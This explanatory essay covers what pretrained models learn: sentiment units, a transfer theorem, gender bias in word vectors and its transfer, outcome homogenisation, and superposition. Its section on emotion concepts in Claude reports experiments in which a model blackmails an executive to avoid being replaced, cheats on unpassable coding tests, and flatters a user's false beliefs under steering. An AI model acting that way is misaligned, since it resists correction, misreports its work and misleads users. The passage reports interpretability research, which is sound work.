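Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the unit formed. Their best guess was that sentiment is such an important part of a review that knowing it helps to predict the text. As a made-up example, suppose half of all film reviews are favourable, and a review has just reached the words "This film is". In a favourable review, the next word is "great" with probability 0.20 and "awful" with probability 0.02. In an unfavourable review, these probabilities are reversed, and every other word is equally likely in both kinds of review. A model that ignores sentiment can do no better than give each of the two words a probability of 0.11. Tracking sentiment lowers the average loss at this position by about 0.09 nats.

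A reviewer's opinion affects whether they later write "recommend", "unfortunately" or "refund". A network that stores the opinion once can therefore use it to predict words at many positions.

This doesn't explain why the category sits in one unit. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's design may play a part, because its gates act on each unit separately. A transformer's residual stream has no special dimensions, so one would expect a direction there instead of a single unit. Sofroniew and colleagues cite later work by Tigges and colleagues that found a sentiment direction in large language models, which also influenced the output.

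### From next-word probabilities to a classifier

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, formalize this intuition as a theorem. They start with a perfect model, which gives every possible next word its true probability. We can then treat classifying a review as sentence completion by adding a prompt such as "This film is" to the end and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "awful" as the next word. Without the prompt, the most likely next word is something like "The", which reveals little about the review's sentiment.

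The comparison is a linear function of the probabilities. Write $p^*(w\mid s)$ for the true probability that word $w$ follows text $s$, and give each word in the vocabulary a weight $v(w)$. The score of a text is

$$\sum_w v(w)\,p^*(w\mid s).$$

In the film example, let "great" have a weight of 5.56, "awful" a weight of −5.56 and all other words a weight of zero. The score is then +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones.

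The theorem assumes that the task is $(\tau,B)$-natural, meaning that some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in size, gives a score of this kind with an average classification loss of at most $\tau$. A suitable loss is the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side and at least 1 in size, and otherwise equals how far the score falls short of that. Its average is never lower than the error rate. The film example has $\tau=0$ and $B=5.56$.

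A real model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which its average cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The proof gets from $\epsilon$ to the classifier's loss in three steps:

1. If the model's excess loss on one text is $e$, a result called Pinsker's inequality limits the differences between its probabilities and the true ones. Ignoring their signs, they add up to at most $\sqrt{2e}$. No weight is larger than $B$, so the score is wrong by at most $B\sqrt{2e}$.
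2. An error in the score changes the hinge loss by no more than its own size. Averaged over all reviews, the hinge loss therefore rises by at most $B\sqrt{2\bar e}$, where $\bar e$ is the average excess loss on reviews.
3. Reviews may be only a fraction $\gamma$ of the text that the model learned to predict. In the worst case all of its excess loss falls on them, and $\bar e$ is $\epsilon/\gamma$.

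Together these give

$$\text{classification loss}\;\le\;\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The extra loss is thus of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so cutting $\epsilon$ to a quarter halves it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the corpus contains only reviews, the bound for the film example is 0.25. If reviews are 1% of the corpus, the bound rises to 2.5, which is useless because a classifier that scores every text as zero already has a loss of 1. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly than in this worst case, and they also prove a tighter bound. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss for ordinary text, so we can't calculate $\epsilon$ for an actual model. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for predicting accuracy.

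The researchers tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2. They trained linear classifiers on its activations and on its next-word probabilities to sort sentences from film reviews into two classes and sentences from news articles into four topics. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| What the classifier reads | Film reviews | Film reviews with prompt | News topics | News topics with prompt |
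|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 final activations | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 768 random mixtures of all probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |

A classifier that uses only a few well-chosen words works fairly well, which supports the idea that classification can be treated as sentence completion. Adding a prompt usually helps, as expected from the theorem, because it makes the relevant words more probable and so allows smaller weights.

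The theorem is about the model's probabilities, but the activations do better than the probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues partly explain this by proving a similar bound for classifiers that read the average of the model's output word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. Under a further assumption, this average is a linear function of the activations. In GPT-2 that relationship holds only roughly, with an error of 18 to 39% depending on the texts. Classifiers that read the average are also less accurate than those that read the activations (83.3% against 87.5% on film reviews without a prompt), so some of what makes the activations useful remains unexplained.

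### A question that hardly affects the next word

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that tasks are natural. Suppose the task were instead to classify the same reviews by whether they contain an even or odd number of words. A perfect model's predictions would be almost identical in the two cases. If the differences between the two sets of probabilities added up to 0.0001, compared with 0.36 for sentiment, the weights would have to be at least 20,000 to get scores of +1 and −1. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, the bound would then be nearly 900. Lowering it to 0.25, the bound for the sentiment task, would require an excess loss about 13 million times smaller.

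The model could still succeed when the bound is useless, because its activations could contain the word count for some other reason. Radford and colleagues cite earlier work on LSTMs with units that tracked the position within a line. But that position helps predict when the line will end, while nothing in pretraining rewards a network for representing whether a review has 212 words or 213.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides more direct evidence, from models trained to predict the next move in a board game. Two different positions can allow exactly the same legal moves, and a model that only has to give a legal next move doesn't need to tell them apart. The researchers applied the models to new tasks that depend on the full position, and found that the models' answers for two positions were more alike when both allowed the same moves. The models had tended to group positions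 by their legal next moves, and carried this grouping into tasks where it was the wrong one.

### Which tasks gain from pretraining

The categories of a pretrained model therefore may not serve every downstream task equally well. Radford and colleagues' results were uneven. On 598,000 reviews from Yelp, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all the labels it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used common word sequences. Yelp reviewers write about businesses, where location and hospitality matter, and product reviews rarely mention these. The network did worse still at judging how closely related two image captions are. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.79 with the correct ratings, compared with 0.86 for an earlier model trained on books.

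Those failures come mostly from the training text, but the training task matters too. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines its influence in two models for prostate MRI scans. ProFound had learned to fill in hidden parts of scans, and ProViCNet had learned to tell patches of scans apart, guided by biopsy-confirmed lesions. The researchers fine-tuned both models for five tasks.

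ProFound did best on tasks that resemble filling in an image. It beat specialised models by 20.7% at correcting distortions and by 15.9% at sharpening scans. Pretraining barely helped with grading how suspicious a scan looks, where the pretrained model scored 0.634 and the same network trained from scratch scored 0.620. Huang and colleagues report the opposite pattern for ProViCNet, which gained most on grading scans and outlining lesions. In both models, the gains were larger where fine-tuning had changed the internal features less.

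This is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. Some of them must be wrong, because the paper prints the same two gains, 21.23% and 8.99%, for both models on grading and outlining. The comparison also covers only five tasks, and the two models differ in architecture and data as well as in training task.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, made a much cleaner comparison for language by training pairs of models, with 17 million to 1 billion weights, on the same data of up to 2 trillion tokens. One model in each pair predicted the next token, while the other filled in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as BERT does. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a gap-filling model with 150 million weights scored 89.2, while a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. Gap-filling models were also better at finding relevant documents,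 and next-token models were better on average at text-generation tasks.

Weller and colleagues trained each finished model on the other model's task for 50 billion tokens, but this did not remove the difference. At 400 million weights, the converted next-token model scored 41.4 at finding documents, close to the 42.2 of the model that had filled gaps from the start, but it barely improved at judging sentence pairs. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) is more favourable to combining the two tasks and recommends next-token prediction first, then gap-filling. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's smaller training set of 100 billion tokens, since a model learns from every token when it predicts the next one but only from the hidden tokens when it fills gaps.

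These differences are modest. A score of 88.2 means that next-token prediction produces categories that work well for classification, even if another training task works better. A third training task, spotting replaced words, doesn't avoid the trade-off either. According to *UltraBERT* (2026), researchers consider it better for classification, but it makes the model worse at retrieval.

The theorem also suggests that among models with the same training task, those with a lower loss should do better downstream. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that downstream results plotted against loss fell on one curve for models of different sizes, trained in different ways. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar losses had different accuracies, and sometimes the model with the lower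 loss did worse. Both findings can be right. Many of the first study's benchmarks measure how well a model predicts a correct answer, which is close to the pretraining task. The second study fine-tuned its models, which changes their weights, and the theorem covers only classifiers that use a model whose weights stay fixed.

Outside ordinary language, pretraining can contribute little or even make results worse. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which this sometimes happened with models trained on molecules.

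### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found a pattern much like the sentiment unit in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest pattern of variation among the 171 emotion directions they studied runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones and accounts for 26% of the total variation. The second strongest runs roughly from subdued emotions to intense ones and accounts for 15%. For 45 of the emotions, the researchers compared these patterns with people's ratings from a psychological study and found correlations of 0.81 for the first and 0.66 for the second. They did not find this surprising, since even simple word vectors might show a similar arrangement.

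Unlike word vectors, the model's layers can account for negation. The early layers respond to an emotion word in much the same way whether a user writes of feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, the response to the negated version has dropped almost to zero. A model needs this kind of processing to classify a review that calls a film neither brilliant nor moving.

The directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next. Their readings at the last token before Claude's reply correlated with the reply's emotional tone at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The researchers also trained a probe to find a lasting emotional state that a character might have without showing it. The probe did well on new examples of the same kind as its training data, but it failed the extension test because on ordinary documents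 it responded weakly, and to passages with little emotional content.

The same directions gave largely similar readings in the base model, so the categories probably come mainly from pretraining. Later training changed how strongly some of them respond. The categories also affect tasks that have little to do with stories. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the earlier version used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting the same amount of "desperate" lowered it to 0%, as did adding "calm".

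In another experiment, the model had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. As the researchers moved from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% of runs. In one run where it cheated, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

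A single scale from bad to good cannot explain these results. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction made the model blackmail less often. Adding a little of the "angry" direction made it blackmail more often, but adding a lot tended to make it reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it no secret to use as a threat. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to flatter users and go along with false beliefs, while subtracting them made it harsher. With "loving" added, for example, it encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future.

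The drop from 22% to 0% suggests that "desperate" contributes to blackmail even without steering, but it doesn't show that the model feels desperate. The same directions respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, as one would expect if the model learned them to predict what people write. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns of behaviour that such representations produce "functional emotions", and leave open whether any experience accompanies them. They also don't treat the lack of a lasting emotional state as evidence against experience. A person's sadness usually persists, but a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens at any point, so it may not have to keep such a state active.

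## How associations between gender and occupation reach applications

A base model learns to connect "nurse" with women from the same text that connects "refund" with disappointed customers. Representing sentiment helps a company that sorts reviews, but associating occupations with gender may be a problem for one that sorts job applications. The model learns these associations from the same word statistics that give it categories such as topics and months. How much harm they do in an application depends partly on whether they remain after developers adapt the model.

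### A gender direction in word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured where occupation names lay along the resulting direction. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were furthest towards "she", while maestro, skipper and philosopher were among those furthest towards "he".

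Ten crowd workers in the US then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings correlated with the positions of the words at 0.51. The positions also agreed well (0.81) with those in another set of vectors that a different method, GloVe, had produced from web pages, so neither journalism nor word2vec is likely to be the cause.

One pair of words gives a noisy measure of gender, since "man" can also refer to people in general or mean "to staff". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between the word vectors in ten pairs, including "daughter" and "son", "herself" and "himself", and "Mary" and "John". A single direction, which they called the gender direction $g$, accounted for most of the variation among these ten differences, far more than a single direction would for ten random vectors.

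Bolukbasi and colleagues measured bias using the cosine of the angle between a word's vector and $g$. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The average cosine for 327 occupations, ignoring signs, was 0.08. They took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. However, randomly oriented vectors of 300 numbers would average about 0.05, so the match between the order of the occupations and people's ratings is better evidence.

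Simply counting how often words appear together would have given the wrong gender association for some occupations. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual. Word vectors partly avoid this error because they depend on a word's relations with the whole vocabulary. For the same reason, the vectors for the months still formed a circle after the associations between months were erased.

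This also means that gender can affect the similarity of two words that have nothing to do with gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". To measure how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from both vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and measured the similarity again. If it fell from 0.30 to 0.10, for example, they would attribute two thirds of the original similarity to gender. The share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", and about zero for "pitcher" and "softball".

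Their method for removing bias starts with the same subtraction, which is a form of ablation. For every word that should be neutral, it replaces the vector $w$ with

$$\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This also removes a useful distinction, because "grandfather" has a legal meaning ("to grandfather a regulation") that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced gender bias while the vectors remained good at analogies and at grouping related concepts.

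### Scoring an association

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, developed a score that needs no gender direction. It compares a word $w$ with two lists of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

Suppose $A$ contains "she" and "woman", $B$ contains "he" and "man", and four occupations have these made-up cosines:

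| Word | she | woman | he | man | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| librarian | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| captain | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| engineer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.15 |

"Nurse" has an average cosine of 0.45 with the female words and 0.25 with the male words, so its score is the difference, 0.20. To compare two groups of words, Caliskan and colleagues subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here nurse and librarian average 0.15, captain and engineer average −0.10, and the standard deviation is about 0.135, which gives an effect size of about 1.9. They then shuffle the words between the groups to see how often chance would produce a larger difference.

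Caliskan and colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how much faster people respond when they pair concepts they find similar. Using GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, they reproduced every human association they tested. The table gives some of the effect sizes.

| Association | People | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
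| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two columns are not directly comparable, because one describes differences among people's response times and the other describes differences among words. For two groups of equal size, the effect size for word vectors can't exceed 2, which it reaches when all the words within each group have the same score. Dividing every score by ten leaves the effect size unchanged, so it measures how cleanly the two groups separate rather than how strong the association is. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives another reason for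 caution with these results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

The comparison with employment statistics doesn't depend on that effect size. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared a single-word version of the score with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. Although trained only on text, the vectors reflected the gender makeup of these occupations fairly accurately.

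An accurate association can still do harm. The fact that most engineers are men helps a model predict the next pronoun in a story about an engineer, but it is irrelevant in hiring because it doesn't show whether a particular woman is a good engineer. Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the word vectors, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. A program that screened résumés with such vectors could repeat the employers' discrimination, but Caliskan and colleagues did not test one.

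### Whether fine-tuning keeps the association

The bias transfer hypothesis is the claim that biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into the tasks developers fine-tune it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this hypothesis on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They changed the pretrained model's bias, fine-tuned the model and measured whether the bias of the resulting classifier had changed too.

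One task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset had over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the classifier was right when the biography had originally used "she" and when it had used "he". Before fine-tuning, they measured the model's bias by how much higher a probability it assigned to "she" than to "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", after correcting for each pronoun's probability without the occupation.

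When Steed and colleagues removed a bias direction from RoBERTa's word representations, the pronoun bias fell but the classifier hardly changed, even though the correlation between the two measurements across occupations (0.43) had suggested transfer. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A network with random weights and no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained model's), which it could only have learned from the biographies.

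The initial correlation of 0.43 therefore probably arose because the pretraining text and the biographies come from a culture with the same stereotypes. A regression supported this explanation. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative accuracy on women, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%.

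Balancing the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. When the researchers used equal numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation, the gaps stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones). Balancing the numbers doesn't change what the biographies contain, and men and women in the same occupation may describe their work differently.

Pretraining mattered more in Steed and colleagues' second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ordinary classifiers too often flag harmless comments that contain words such as "gay". The researchers removed every mention of 50 such identity terms from the fine-tuning data. The original pattern of bias disappeared in a network without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but remained in the pretrained model, RoBERTa (0.93), which classified the single word "gay" as toxic. They suspect that RoBERTa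 had learned from web text that people often use the word as an insult. If so, the base model's association did reach this application, even after the word was removed from the fine-tuning data.

### Results that favour transfer

About a year earlier, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about bias corrections in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They also used RoBERTa, but added an extra fine-tuning stage. In one experiment, they first trained the model to detect hate speech on the social network Gab, penalizing it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then discarded its final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest, without any penalty, to detect hate speech from a white supremacist forum.

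The test for bias used harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that mentioned such groups. A classifier without the extra stage correctly classified 73% of them as harmless. Adding the extra stage raised this to 77% without the penalty and 81% with it. The correction lasted through a second round of training on different data, although a penalty in the final stage itself did better, at 84%. These figures are averages, and results varied a lot between runs, especially for the classifier without the extra stage.

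The results for gender and occupation were weaker. Jin and colleagues trained a model to predict occupations from biographies, with a correction that kept another classifier from predicting gender from the model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model to work out which person a pronoun refers to. It scored 9.3 points higher on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 10.5 points without the correction, but only 8.0 points in a model that skipped the occupation task, so training on that task added more bias than the correction removed.

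The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues edited the word representations of a finished model, and fine-tuning could restore what they had removed. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network on a related task so that it learned to classify text without relying on the identity words. They found that when the final stage of training began, the network was under only weak pressure to rely on those words again. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of findings broadly consistent, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what pretraining taught.

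The amount of fine-tuning data also affects how much bias transfers. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) reports Wang and colleagues' finding that a vision model's pretraining bias affects later tasks only if the fine-tuning data is scarce or itself biased. Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP's biases affect tasks it performs without fine-tuning. If the same holds for language models, studies of fine-tuned classifiers may underestimate transfer in a chatbot that an employer prompts to rank applicants without fine-tuning it, because there is no new training data to weaken the associations it already has.

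### Ten versions of CLIP

Ramos and colleagues tested whether bias transfers from CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to systems built on it. They started with 29 versions of CLIP that differed in architecture and training, and chose ten with similar general performance but different levels of bias. They connected each of the ten to Microsoft's Phi-3 language model to make a system that can describe images and answer questions about them. They kept both models frozen and trained only a small network between them, using the same data each time.

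The researchers then compared several measures of bias before and after this adaptation, for gender, skin tone and other attributes. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). But with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A single score was also not enough to measure the original models' bias. When the researchers grouped photographs by content, the models' bias rankings changed. For example, the version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on photographs with guitars. A model that shows little gender bias on a general test may therefore be a poor choice for a particular application.

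Ramos and colleagues think transfer was hard to find because the adapted models had become nearly alike. They measured which images each model represents as similar and compared these patterns across models. Average agreement rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after, and its spread shrank to less than a fifth of its earlier size. They conclude that adaptation to a frozen language model makes CLIP's own bias largely irrelevant.

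But the language model was also pretrained, and all ten systems used the same one. If it had biases about gender or skin tone, all ten systems could have inherited them, and comparing the systems would not have revealed this. The experiment is evidence that bias from one pretrained part can disappear, but it does not show how much bias came from the shared language model.

### One applicant and ten employers

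A shared component matters even if it makes no single application less accurate. Suppose ten employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the systems make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If they make identical mistakes, all ten reject the same one in five qualified applicants.

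Bommasani and colleagues used the term outcome homogenisation in 2022 for cases where the same people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. One way to measure it is to divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent.

Real systems would probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose the base model handles the résumés of 10% of qualified applicants badly, perhaps because they describe their work in an unusual way. Each system rejects these applicants 80% of the time and other qualified applicants 13.3% of the time, independently within each group. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the chance of being rejected by all ten is now

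$$0.1\times0.8^{10}+0.9\times0.133^{10}\approx0.011.$$

| How the systems err | Wrongly rejected by one system | Also rejected by a second system | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Partly alike | 20% | 40% | 1 in 93 |
| Identically | 20% | 100% | 1 in 5 |

The third column gives the chance that a second system rejects a qualified applicant whom the first has rejected. That chance only doubles from the first row to the second, while the chance of complete exclusion rises about 100,000-fold. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in all three cases, so auditors would have to send the same applications to several systems to see the difference.

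Systems built on different base models can also share errors if they are fine-tuned on the same data. In Steed and colleagues' experiment, the network without pretraining had nearly the same gaps between men and women as RoBERTa, because both had learned from the same biographies. Two employers who buy different models but fine-tune them on the same public dataset could therefore disadvantage the same groups. However, the experiment measured averages for whole occupations, and two systems with the same average gap may still reject different individuals.

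### Correcting a shared flaw at its source

On the other hand, a flaw in a shared model can be corrected once for all the applications built on it. Jin and colleagues argue that removing bias separately in every application is less practical, because it takes fairness measures suited to the task and often data on users' gender, ethnicity or dialect, which many developers don't have. If the supplier of the base model does this work, everyone who builds on it can benefit.

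The example of the ten employers shows how large the benefit of correcting the base model could be. Suppose the correction lowers the rejection rate for the badly handled 10% from 80% to 50%. Each system's overall error rate falls only from 20% to 17%, but the chance of being rejected by all ten employers falls from 1 in 93 to about 1 in 10,000. If a single employer makes the same correction instead, the chance falls only to 1 in 149.

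This calculation assumes that the correction survives in all ten systems. Correcting the base model has the best chance of removing a flaw that every application inherits from it. If the flaw comes from the fine-tuning data, as it mostly did for surgeons in Steed and colleagues' experiment, changing the base model will do little. Applications fine-tuned before the correction also keep the old weights until somebody retrains them.

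Correcting several biases at once is harder than correcting one. Jin and colleagues tried to reduce bias about identity groups, African American English and gender in a single model. One version of their method failed on the pronoun task in five of six runs, producing classifiers too inaccurate to use. Other combinations worked better, but some reduced a particular bias less than a model trained to correct only that bias did. Jin and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep testing each finished application for bias, even when its base model has been corrected.

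## The neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and why neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers chose the categories of gender and emotion in advance and then looked for them. To find categories nobody has thought of, they have to start from the model. The most direct way is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it most, and work out what those inputs have in common. Someone who did this with Radford and colleagues' network could have found the sentiment unit without training a classifier. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in an image model, explains that this approach is appealing because researchers might be able to reverse-engineer whole networks if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. But researchers already knew of neurons that had no obvious meaning.

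### A neuron that seemed to have several jobs

The most famous of these neurons is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. The model learned from photographs that people labelled, but nobody chose what its intermediate neurons should respond to. The dispute over whether language models have readable neurons began with InceptionV1.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported that a neuron numbered 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these had nothing in common, because images generated to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs is called polysemantic. Its value is hard to interpret, because a high value for 4e:55, for example, could mean a cat or a car. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret.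 If a neuron with two meanings feeds into one with three, the connection has six possible interpretations.

Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show where such mixtures come from. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer appeared to spread the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They thought the network did this to save space, and gave it as an example of superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a photograph, so the same neurons could represent both, and later layers could recover the car from their combined activity.

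### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. Its input is a list of $n$ made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $x$ to a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

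$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

The matrix $W$ gives each feature a direction in the compressed space. To read a feature back, the network measures how strongly $h$ points in that direction, adds a number $b$ (the bias), and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

which is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers choose.

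Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions, 1 and −1. When only the first is active, the output for the second is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, the correct value. When both are fully active, they cancel out and the network recovers neither.

Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° = 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for all other pairs. A bias of −0.31 cancels the overlap between neighbours. Suppose only one feature is active, with a value of 1. Its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours' outputs are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two come out negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The network identifies the right feature but underestimates its value.

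If features 1 and 3 are active together, each comes to 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 overlaps with both, so its output is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, even though it is inactive. When two neighbouring features are active instead, the network recovers both correctly, because their overlap cancels the bias.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
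|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the pentagon is worth these errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose, for simplicity, that every feature is equally important and is either 0 or 1. A network without the pentagon could use its two dimensions for two of the features, recover those perfectly, and output a fixed best estimate for each of the other three. If each feature is active 1% of the time, that network has an average loss of 0.030, compared with 0.006 for the pentagon. If each is active half the time, the pentagon does worse, with a loss of 1.47 compared with 0.75.

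Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence on sparsity when they trained such networks to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. A network without ReLU always kept the five most important features. A network with ReLU did the same when features were active all the time, but it represented more of them as they became sparser. It started with the less important ones, which it first arranged in opposite pairs.

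Suppose the two numbers in the pentagon example are the values of two neurons, and feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis. That neuron has a value of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5. Someone who collected the inputs that activate it would find three unrelated kinds of input.

Besides neurons with several meanings, superposition predicts that a network will combine things because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, and that a network with less room will combine more of them. Language seems ideal for this, since most topics are absent from most sentences. But Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

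### Two discouraging results from 2023

The first attempts to measure how many neurons in language models are readable gave very low numbers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages, and the researchers compared these predictions with its actual responses. Only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by their most generous measure.

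In the same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Older studies had found similar results. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites Geva and colleagues, who found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. These findings don't by themselves establish superposition, which is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe in neurons.

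Much of the field accepted that explanation and turned from reading neurons directly to using sparse autoencoders. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons in *NeuronScope*, and proposed a system of several AI agents to deal with it.

### A V shape

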